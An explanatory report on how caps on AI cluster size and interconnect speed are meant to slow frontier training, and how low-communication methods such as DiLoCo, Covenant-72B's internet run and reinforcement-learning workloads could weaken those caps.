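# Reinforcement learning, loosely coupled compute and the limits of capping AI cluster size

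## What cluster-size limits restrict and why they were expected to slow AI training

Developers train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, on accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C). A single accelerator is far too slow, so developers connect thousands into a cluster. Since 2022 the US government and some researchers have written or proposed rules to control clusters or the wiring inside them. A cluster-size limit restricts groups of connected accelerators above a set capacity, or requires their owners to register them. An interconnect cap limits the speed of the links between accelerators, or how many accelerators may share fast links.

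Two units recur in these rules. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication, and a total such as 10^25 FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put that speed at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so counts of how many chips a threshold covers can differ by a factor of two depending on which number format is used.

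### Three tiers of connection

The fastest links join accelerators into a scale-up domain, a group that works almost as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 accelerators in one rack, and each can send about 7,200 Gbit/s to the others while receiving at the same rate. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, doubles that rate. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in the same way.

A slower data-centre network, called the scale-out network, connects many scale-up domains into a cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, treats 400 Gbit/s or more as standard for these connections, and the newest equipment gives each accelerator 800 Gbit/s.

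Wide-area links connect sites, and their speed depends mostly on how much the owner will pay. One wavelength of light on a leased fibre commonly carries 100 to 800 Gbit/s, and a fibre pair can carry dozens of wavelengths, but all the accelerators at a site share the total. Household internet connections are much slower. Rahman gives average speeds, as of April 2026, of 310 Mbit/s down and 57 Mbit/s up in the United States, and 207 Mbit/s down and 47 Mbit/s up in China. A 100 Mbit/s connection is 4,000 times slower than a 400 Gbit/s data-centre link and 72,000 times slower than a link inside the NVL72 rack.

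### From pre-training to inference

Pre-training is the first training stage. The model begins as a large set of random numbers, its weights, and learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. One step goes as follows:

1. Several copies of the model each take a different slice of the current batch of text.
2. Each copy predicts the next word at every position, and the training program measures how wrong the predictions were.
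3. The program works backwards through the model to compute a gradient: for every weight, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error.
4. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every copy applies the same averaged update, and the next step begins.

Engineers call this arrangement data parallelism. Averaging at every step makes a thousand copies equivalent to one model that reads the whole batch. If the copies skip the averaging, each one drifts towards weights that suit its own slice of the data and benefits less from the others' work.

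The exchange involves a lot of data because a gradient holds one number for each weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, so at two bytes per number, each copy produces 810 gigabytes of gradient per step. Sending that once over a 100 Mbit/s line would take 18 hours, while a data centre spreads the load over many fast links and finishes in seconds. A model of this size is also too large for any single accelerator; an H100, for example, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split each copy across many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results many times within a step. The heaviest of that traffic normally stays inside the scale-up domain.

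Post-training is all the training a model receives after pre-training. Some of it is fine-tuning on chosen examples, and a large part is now reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores each attempt, called a rollout. A set of machines called the learner then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

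Inference means running a trained model to produce output without changing its weights. It involves no gradients, so accelerators answering different requests don't need to exchange data. Generating a rollout is also inference, even though it happens during training. Rahman therefore treats pre-training as the phase that needs the most communication, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as easier to spread over distant hardware.

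### What the rules count

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the US government's main attempt to count clusters. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule to implement this in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty a year later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Rahman, also at MIRI, describes the treaty's limit on unregistered hardware as the most restrictive proposal in the literature.

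| | Executive Order 14110 | Draft BIS rule | Treaty by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster threshold | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second | More than 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s between machines |
| Location | One data centre | No single-site condition | Sharing a site is enough by itself |
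| Threshold for training runs | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training; approval needed above 10^22 |
| Duty | Report the cluster | Report every quarter | Move the chips to declared, monitored facilities |

At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations a second is about 101,000 H100s, or roughly 6,300 times the treaty's threshold. A cluster running at that speed without pause would reach 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in under twelve days. The cluster duty therefore applied only to owners who could produce a reportable model quickly. Anyone with 50,000 H100s could reach the same total by running them for longer, without registering a cluster, though they would still have had to report the model.

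The order and the draft rule differ in ways that matter for a developer with several sites. The order covered only machines in one data centre, with network links above 100 Gbit/s. The draft rule raised the speed to 300 Gbit/s, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). It also dropped the words about a single data centre, as shown by the definition in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The draft covers machines "transitively connected" at the higher speed, meaning directly or through other machines. That wording might have reached neighbouring buildings linked by very fast fibre, but it would have missed sites with slower connections, whatever their combined size.

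The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models powerful enough to be dangerous. Until the department settled on its own definition, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a single-site cluster above the 10^20 threshold. The same run split across three sites, each below that threshold, would not have counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the draft rule.

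Unlike the two US texts, the treaty would restrict what people can build. Its definition of a "covered chip cluster" also joins its conditions with "or", where the order used "and". Accelerators count as a cluster if they share a location, if the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together over any network. One NVL72 rack exceeds the speed threshold about tenfold. Parties would have 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

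Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly so that hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed it by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. They also calculated how long an unregistered cluster would take to break the rules on training. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years, which they consider somewhat impractical for an evader.

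By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in only about ten weeks. This limit is lower because 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. A treaty cannot recall those models, so this one aims to prevent large modifications to them, and it treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but leaves open whether the operations that generate rollouts count towards the total, which greatly affects how much reinforcement learning the limit allows.

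The memory condition was added later. The first version counted only computing speed, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why. The treaty used a threshold of 25 Gbit/s because that is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, on the assumption that ordinary connections were too slow for training. Rahman's simulations then suggested otherwise. Under the old wording, an evader could fill a site with 50 older Nvidia A100s, whose combined speed is just under 16 H100-equivalents but which hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a much larger model than 16 H100s can hold. The new wording allows only 16 such chips per site.

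### Caps on the links themselves

The export rule that BIS issued in October 2022 to keep advanced accelerators out of China covered chips that had both high arithmetic speed and a total data rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second (4,800 Gbit/s), counting both directions. Chips below either threshold could still be sold, so Nvidia released the A800 and later the H800, which kept the AI arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate threshold and controlled chips by arithmetic performance and by performance per unit of chip area.

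The episode is the closest there has been to a real-world test of an interconnect cap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and V3 was close to the frontier when it came out. This does not prove that slower links had no effect, since DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into reducing traffic between chips. But the cap still allowed link speeds well above the level at which pre-training becomes impractical, and it did not limit the number of chips in a cluster.

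Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, proposed in 2024 to close that second gap with a "fixed set". The hardware would let each accelerator exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of others, and would limit all its other connections to a low speed. A buyer abroad could then run existing models or train small ones, but could not combine many purchases into one large training cluster. The proposal depends even more than the treaty on the assumption that large-scale work needs fast links everywhere.

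### The argument behind the caps

These proposals differ in purpose and severity, yet they share a chain of reasoning:

1. More capable models come mainly from larger training runs, so frontier capability needs frontier-scale training.
2. A run of that size finishes in useful time only on thousands of accelerators.
3. Those accelerators exchange so much data that they need fast links, which in practice puts them in one cluster.
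4. Such a cluster is expensive, power-hungry and dependent on a few suppliers, so authorities can find it.
5. Authorities that can find such clusters can cap them, and the cap slows frontier training and, with it, frontier capability.

Scher and colleagues accept step 1 as a working proxy. They would rather limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They acknowledge that the proxy becomes less reliable over time. By the estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year, and the cluster size worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. At that pace, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 within three years. The treaty therefore bans much AI research, because its hardware limits would otherwise soon have little effect. Scher and colleagues also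 mention inference-time scaling, which improves a model's answers by using more compute on each one, as an early sign that capability may be starting to depend less on large training runs.

The arithmetic for step 2 is hard to dispute. Training Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, and 16 H100s would take 76 years at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume.

A cluster-size limit depends most on step 3. A developer could own 16,000 accelerators as a thousand separate groups of 16, so limiting the size of each group slows the developer only if separate groups work poorly together. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil gives engineering reasons to think they do. Every chip or cable on the route adds a fixed delay, light in fibre travels at only two-thirds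 of its speed in a vacuum, and larger models have more data to move. He considered frontier training over a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. The article adds a caveat about reinforcement learning, which needs fewer updates between chips and which Erdil says researchers do not yet understand well.

Rahman disputes step 3 even for pre-training. He models training methods in which copies of the model work alone for many steps before they synchronise, and concludes that groups below the treaty's threshold could pass 10^24 FLOP over 100 Mbit/s connections. He fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and says he extrapolates them to models 10 to 300 times larger, so the precise costs are uncertain. The treaty's limit is low enough, though, that he estimates two groups of 16 H100s could cross it. They would train a model with 91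 billion weights, about a quarter more than Covenant-72B, the largest published run that used such methods.

Step 4 holds well for big sites. Training runs in 2025 already drew well over 100 megawatts, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Authorities can detect such sites by their power demand and physical footprint, but they can't detect a room with 16 accelerators this way. Step 4 therefore depends on step 3, because authorities can see frontier training only as long as it has to happen in large clusters.

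### Distributed and decentralised training

Developers can train a model outside a single cluster in two ways, and policy writers often use one word for both. Kryś and colleagues propose to distinguish them by who is in charge. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computing power without a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was trained across several data centres, as an example of distributed training. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained on accelerators on different continents.

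Large companies and startups use the same algorithms to spread out training runs, but for different reasons. Large companies do it because no single location can supply enough electricity, and they can afford the fibre to connect several. Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research want to pool hardware that nobody could assemble alone and to offer a counterweight to the large companies.

Distributed training by a large company is the easier problem for a regulator. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one split across several locations. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers for their records. Rahman's evader also fits this definition of distributed training, since one well-funded developer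 runs all the sites, but those sites are small and hidden. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for a related tactic, in which a developer splits one run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a workload large enough to report.

Decentralised training removes the party who would have a legal duty. If participants can join without anyone's approval and the network keeps running when some of them leave, there is no owner to register the cluster and no operator to order a halt. Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that was fully decentralised in this way by mid-2025, though several groups said this was their goal.

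## How much communication different AI workloads need

Whether separate groups of accelerators work well together depends on how long they can compute before they need data from one another, how much data they then exchange, and how fast the link is. Call the computing time T (in seconds), the data D (in bits) and the link speed B (in bits a second). If the accelerators stop and wait during each exchange, the share of time they spend computing, which engineers call utilisation, is

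utilisation = T / (T + D/B)

A site that computes for 90 seconds and then waits 10 seconds for data has a utilisation of 90%. Work is loosely coupled when D/B is so much smaller than T that the accelerators stay almost fully busy even over a slow link. An interconnect cap lowers B. A developer can respond by raising T or reducing D, and the training methods below do both.

The formula changes if the accelerators keep computing while the data travels. They then never have to wait as long as each exchange finishes before the next one starts, which requires a link speed of at least D/T. On a slower link, utilisation falls to B × T/D. Accelerators that overlap computation and communication reach 100% utilisation at a link speed of D/T, while accelerators that wait need a link 19 times faster to reach 95%. However, with overlap, every update arrives after the accelerators have already done more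 work on older weights.

Both versions ignore the fixed delay of a signal crossing the distance. This delay matters little for large transfers. Rahman found no significant effect from a 100-millisecond delay, because sending the data took far longer.

### One model, four workloads

The table applies the formula to a model with 32 billion weights. The time intervals and inference speed are illustrative assumptions, and the data sizes follow from the number of bytes per weight.

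| Workload | Assumptions | Data per exchange | Link speed with overlap | Link speed for 95% utilisation without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange at every step | 4 bytes per weight, 5-second steps, two sites | 128 GB | 205 Gbit/s | 3,900 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, full precision | As above, but one merge every 100 steps | 128 GB | 2 Gbit/s | 39 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, compressed | As above, with 4 bits per weight | 16 GB | 0.26 Gbit/s | 4.9 Gbit/s |
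| Weight synchronisation in reinforcement learning | 2 bytes per weight, one update every 10 minutes | 64 GB | 0.85 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s |
| Inference | 10,000 tokens a second per site, 4 bytes per token | Text only | 0.0003 Gbit/s | Not applicable |

The first row is ordinary data parallelism across two sites. More sites need somewhat faster links. In the usual method, sites pass partial sums around a ring, and each of N sites sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is 1.75 times as much with eight sites as with two. More accelerators per site also raise the requirement because they shorten each training step. Using two-byte numbers would halve the requirement.

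In the DiLoCo method, sites train separately and occasionally merge their models. In reinforcement learning, the learner sends updated weights to the rollout workers, and the traffic depends on how often it does so. Sending an update every minute instead of every ten minutes would require 8.5 Gbit/s. Developers can also compress these updates, which the next section covers.

Once a site has the model, inference moves only prompts and answers. These consist of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and four bytes are enough to identify each one, so even a busy site sends less data than a video call. The site needs to download each version of the model only once, which takes about 85 minutes for 64 GB at 100 Mbit/s.

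With overlap, every row except the first fits under the treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s and the executive order's 100 Gbit/s. Link speed alone does not separate reinforcement learning from pre-training, because weight synchronisation needs a link speed between those of the two DiLoCo rows. Reinforcement learning and pre-training differ in how much their kind of loose coupling harms the model, and there are now several years of experiments on this for pre-training.

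### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted an older idea from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and keeps a copy of them.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often written H, without contacting the others.
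3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the stored copy. The difference, called an outer gradient, records how far and in what direction that site has moved.
4. The sites exchange and average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the stored copy. It has momentum, meaning that it partly continues in the direction of earlier rounds. Every site adopts the result, and the next round begins.

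Exchanging updates once every H steps instead of at every step cuts the total traffic by a factor of H. In the 2023 experiments, training across eight sites did as well as fully synchronised training and needed 500 times less communication.

Each site still had to send the whole model at once at each merge, so it needed a fast link briefly and no link between merges. It also sat idle during the merge. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) addressed these problems with three changes. They divided the model into fragments and merged them on a staggered schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, one merges at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. They let each site continue training while a fragment was in transit, then blended the merged fragment with the weights that had changed in the meantime. They also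 cut each transmitted number from 32 bits to 4.

In a simulation, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights reached 95% utilisation at 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s. The requirement rose much more slowly than model size because computing time grows faster than the amount of data to exchange. The simulation covered only the links between data centres, and the real training runs used two sites and models with at most 4 billion weights.

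Streaming DiLoCo still kept the sites in step, so one slow or broken site delayed all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, removes that dependence by putting a coordinating program between the sites:

1. Each site trains at its own pace and reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed.
2. When a fragment is due, the coordinator waits for a minimum number of sites (one, in most of the tests) plus a short grace period, and collects the fragment from those that are ready.
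3. It merges these versions, giving more weight to sites that processed more data, and sends the result back.
4. Each site overwrites its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives. A site that has failed can copy a recent state from a healthy one and rejoin.

Google designed *Decoupled DiLoCo* mainly for reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could drop failed machines and continue. The design also reduced the simulated bandwidth requirement across eight data centres to 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism (Douillard, 2026).

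The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre, and more than ten times faster than data parallelism over the same links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calls the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large data-parallel run across regions would reserve faster links first.

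The paper reports that model quality matches data parallelism for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. Douillard gives average scores across text and image benchmarks of 64.1% for the decoupled method and 64.4% for the conventional one. Individual tests differed more. After identical post-training, the decoupled 5-billion-weight model scored lower than the conventional one on general knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%) but higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). Gaps of that size in both directions suggest the tests are noisy, so these results support rough equality at best. Quality also slipped slightly at 16 sites, though the Google team expects larger models and longer runs to make up for that.

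Compression has a limit too. In a test on a 2-billion-weight model, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. Researchers are still working on the merge. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's synchronisation as still bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow or failing machines, and replaces the exact average with approximate mixing between sites. Its experiments only cover models of up to about a billion weights.

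### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the startup Covenant AI and researchers at the Quebec institute Mila released Covenant-72B, a model trained with these methods over the public internet. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Rahman puts the training total at 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about one-eightieth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Each round was limited to 20 contributors and averaged 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. A validator program checked whether each submitted update reduced the model's error and used the results to choose which updates to include.

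Each contributor trained alone for 30 steps and then compressed its outer gradient with SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). SparseLoCo divides the gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That is 14 bits for every 64 numbers, 146 times less than sending them all at 32 bits. The contributor stores what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's gradient, so most of that information still arrives, but later. This helps explain how SparseLoCo can work with 2-bit values when plain 2-bit compression failed in Google's test.

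A round took an average of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, which gives 94.5% utilisation by the formula. Prime Intellect's earlier and much smaller INTELLECT-1 run reached about 82%, with 38 minutes of computing for every 8.3 minutes of communication.

Lidin and colleagues report these 70 seconds for links limited to 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, but these figures are inconsistent. Even after compression, an update for 72 billion weights is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other contributors at 500 Mbit/s would take another ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes a second, which would make the links eight times faster. So Covenant-72B is good evidence that pre-training works over connections of one to four gigabits a second, but weaker evidence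 that it works at household speeds. The slower links might still be enough if communication overlapped with computation, since twelve minutes of traffic would fit inside a 20-minute round.

Covenant-72B is competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, against Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 had nearly twice as many training tokens, but it dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links. Covenant-72B also provides little evidence about very small groups of chips, because each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly above the treaty's registration threshold.

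### The price of loosening

DiLoCo's main drawback is a loss in model quality that grows with the number of separately trained copies, because part of their progress cancels out when the sites average them. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measured how this loss changes with the number of copies and with model size.

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses those measurements to estimate that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised run.

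Rahman's simulator breaks the loss into factors and multiplies them. The product of the first four is the run's efficiency, the fraction of its FLOP that one ordinary cluster would have needed. The last factor adjusts for the quality of the resulting model.

| Factor | Why compute is lost | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Merge interval | Copies drift apart between merges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
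| Compression | Transmitted updates are slightly inaccurate | 0.99 at 150-fold compression |
| Number of copies | Averaging cancels part of each copy's progress | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| Splitting one copy over several sites | Compressed intermediate results are inaccurate | About 0.56 for eight stages, on conservative assumptions |
| Model size | Small sites can't hold a model large enough for the compute | 0.21 to 0.98 |

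The merge-interval factor falls with the logarithm of H, the number of steps between merges. For a model with 250 billion weights it is 1 − 0.05 × log10(H), or about 0.91 for merges every 50 steps. Long gaps between merges therefore reduce efficiency only slightly, as does heavy compression. Most of the efficiency loss comes from the number of copies.

In Rahman's main scenario, with sites below the treaty's threshold and 100 Mbit/s links, a run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in one cluster needs $31 million of hardware, about three times as much as it would in an actual cluster. Each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, so the model is too small for the amount of training it receives, and its quality only matches that of a well-proportioned centralised run of 6.4×10^24 FLOP. Rahman considers this quality penalty too harsh for mild cases, because developers often choose smaller models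 that are cheaper to run, but in this scenario the model receives about seven times more training than would be optimal for its size.

The cost rises sharply once the links are slow enough. Reaching the same 10^25 FLOP costs $13 million at 1 Gbit/s, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. A cap on wide-area links would thus have to be below 57 Mbit/s, the average upload speed of an American home, to be a serious obstacle at this scale.

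The cost rises just as steeply with the size of the run. The hardware costs $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The last tenfold increase in compute raises the cost more than 120-fold, and the resulting model would match a well-proportioned centralised run of only 2.1×10^25 FLOP. If the simulation is roughly right, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents does little to stop a determined developer at 10^24 FLOP but is still a heavy burden at 10^26.

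Rahman extrapolates from the experiments behind his factors to much larger models and up to 250 times as many copies. He says he usually assumes worse results at larger scale. The Google results suggest this is cautious, since the decoupled method improved relative to data parallelism as the models grew. Other assumptions favour the developer, such as having enough fresh text for 10^26 FLOP. That would mean tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web.

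The runs also last up to two years. Rahman bases that limit on the assumption that a treaty has slowed progress in chips and algorithms, so a slow run isn't obsolete when it ends. At today's rates of progress, the same reasoning gives a limit of about four and a half months. A developer working to that deadline would need several times more hardware, spread over more copies of the model, and would lose more efficiency to averaging. The simulation is therefore more informative about evasion under a strict treaty than about competition in an unrestricted market. Rahman regards the finding that runs can cross existing thresholds as robust, but the precise values above 10^26 FLOP as substantially uncertain.

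### How far training over many sites could grow

Epoch AI estimates that training a 671-billion-weight model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years over a 60 Mbit/s internet connection. Low-communication methods greatly reduce this time, and more of them could be combined. INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates that cutting to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger, and hence about 64 times more training compute.

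Another approach is to split the model itself, so that each site holds only some layers and passes intermediate results to the next. The model can then be too large to fit in any single site's memory. The startup Pluralis Research has compressed the traffic between sites up to a hundredfold and trained a model with 8 billion weights this way.

Epoch AI expects hardware to set the limit on decentralised training. As of December 2025, the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the frontier, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, which Epoch AI doubts. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project to date, would perform 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's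 mining hardware, about $30 billion, could reach 3×10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI infers from these comparisons that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade. This estimate is for open networks that have to attract contributors, a limit that doesn't apply to a company or government that already owns the accelerators.

Such an owner can install more fibre instead of using algorithms that reduce communication. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt pre-training run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, with a full gradient exchange at every step. Each step takes 4.8 seconds. At two bytes per weight, the gradient of the hypothetical 72-trillion-weight model is 144 terabytes. A link of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites moves it in about 0.2 seconds, and the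 signal's travel time through the fibre adds 24 milliseconds. Even if computation and communication didn't overlap, the run would take at most 5% longer than in one place. The accelerators would do the same computation as in a single cluster, with no loss from merging separate copies of the model.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would carry 30 times as much data as the large transatlantic cable MAREA. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because using several sites requires more permits and adds points of failure. A limit on computing power per site would be a small burden for such a company, unless the rule counted sites joined by fast fibre as one cluster.

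A developer can therefore spread out pre-training either by paying for fibre or by using more compute over slow links. In Rahman's scenario, the slow-link option takes about three times as much compute at 10^25 FLOP and far more near the frontier. Rollout workers in reinforcement learning need similar link speeds, as the 32-billion-weight example shows, but they never train separate copies of the model, so they avoid the averaging loss that dominates Rahman's estimate. However, they generate rollouts with a model that Epoch AI says is often two to five updates old. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training to the extent that making up for this lag takes less than a threefold increase in compute.

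## How a reinforcement-learning run divides its work

In reinforcement learning, rollout workers generate attempts with a copy of the model, and the learner trains on those attempts. The copy is often a few updates old, so the learner trains on attempts that its current model might not make. Engineers call this lag staleness and count it in updates. How well reinforcement learning works over slow links depends on how much data the workers and the learner exchange and how much staleness training can tolerate.

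### One training cycle

1. A control program draws a batch of prompts from a pool, such as maths problems or bug reports from software projects.
2. Rollout workers generate several answers to each prompt. On tasks that involve tools, the model works in turns: it writes a command, an isolated test computer runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command.
3. A program or another model scores each rollout. It might compare the final answer with the known one, or run tests on the code.
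4. The learner computes gradients from the scored rollouts and updates the weights.
5. The learner sends the new weights to the rollout workers, and the next cycle begins.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed this cycle in *ROLLART*, which describes a training system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. On 32 Nvidia H800s, with an 8-billion-weight model learning to fix software bugs, a cycle took 366 seconds on average. Generation took 54% of that time, the learner's work 23%, and starting the test computers 15%. In reasoning tasks without tools, generation can take up to 83% of the time, according to *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a similar system from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, whereas the learner can process all the tokens of a finished rollout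 at once.

Generation also suits different chips. Writing each token takes little arithmetic but requires reading all the model's weights, so speed depends mostly on how fast an accelerator can read its memory. Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but reads memory about 20% faster. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, a set that costs about the same. On maths problems with long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s. The H800s were faster on a game with many short turns, where the model mostly rereads a growing history.

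Limits on arithmetic speed are looser for rollout generation than they look, because six H20s add up to 0.9 H100-equivalents and two H800s to 2. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow about 100 H20s in an unregistered cluster if it counted only speed, but its memory condition lowers that to 13.

### The GRPO objective

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models. It scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The learner adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

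J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ( min( rᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL ) ]

where

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

rᵢₜ = π_θ(token t of answer i) / π_old(token t of answer i)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, which the learner adjusts |
| E | Average over the prompts and the answers sampled for them |
| G | Number of answers to each prompt |
| yᵢ, \|yᵢ\| | The i-th answer and its length in tokens |
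| Rᵢ | The reward for answer i |
| μ, σ | Mean and standard deviation of the G rewards |
| Aᵢ | Advantage: how much better answer i did than its group |
| π_θ, π_old | Probability that the learner's current model, or the copy that generated the answer, gives to a token after the same preceding text |
| rᵢₜ | How much more likely the token has become since the answer was generated |
| clip | Keeps r between the two limits |
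| ε_low, ε_high | Set the limits, for example 0.2 and 0.28 |
| β, KL | Weight and size of a penalty for drifting away from a reference model; many recent runs set β to zero |

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The learner therefore makes every token of the correct answer more likely, and makes every token of each wrong answer less likely, a third as strongly. If the model had been right three times out of four, the wrong answer would have had an advantage of −1.73 and each correct one 0.58.

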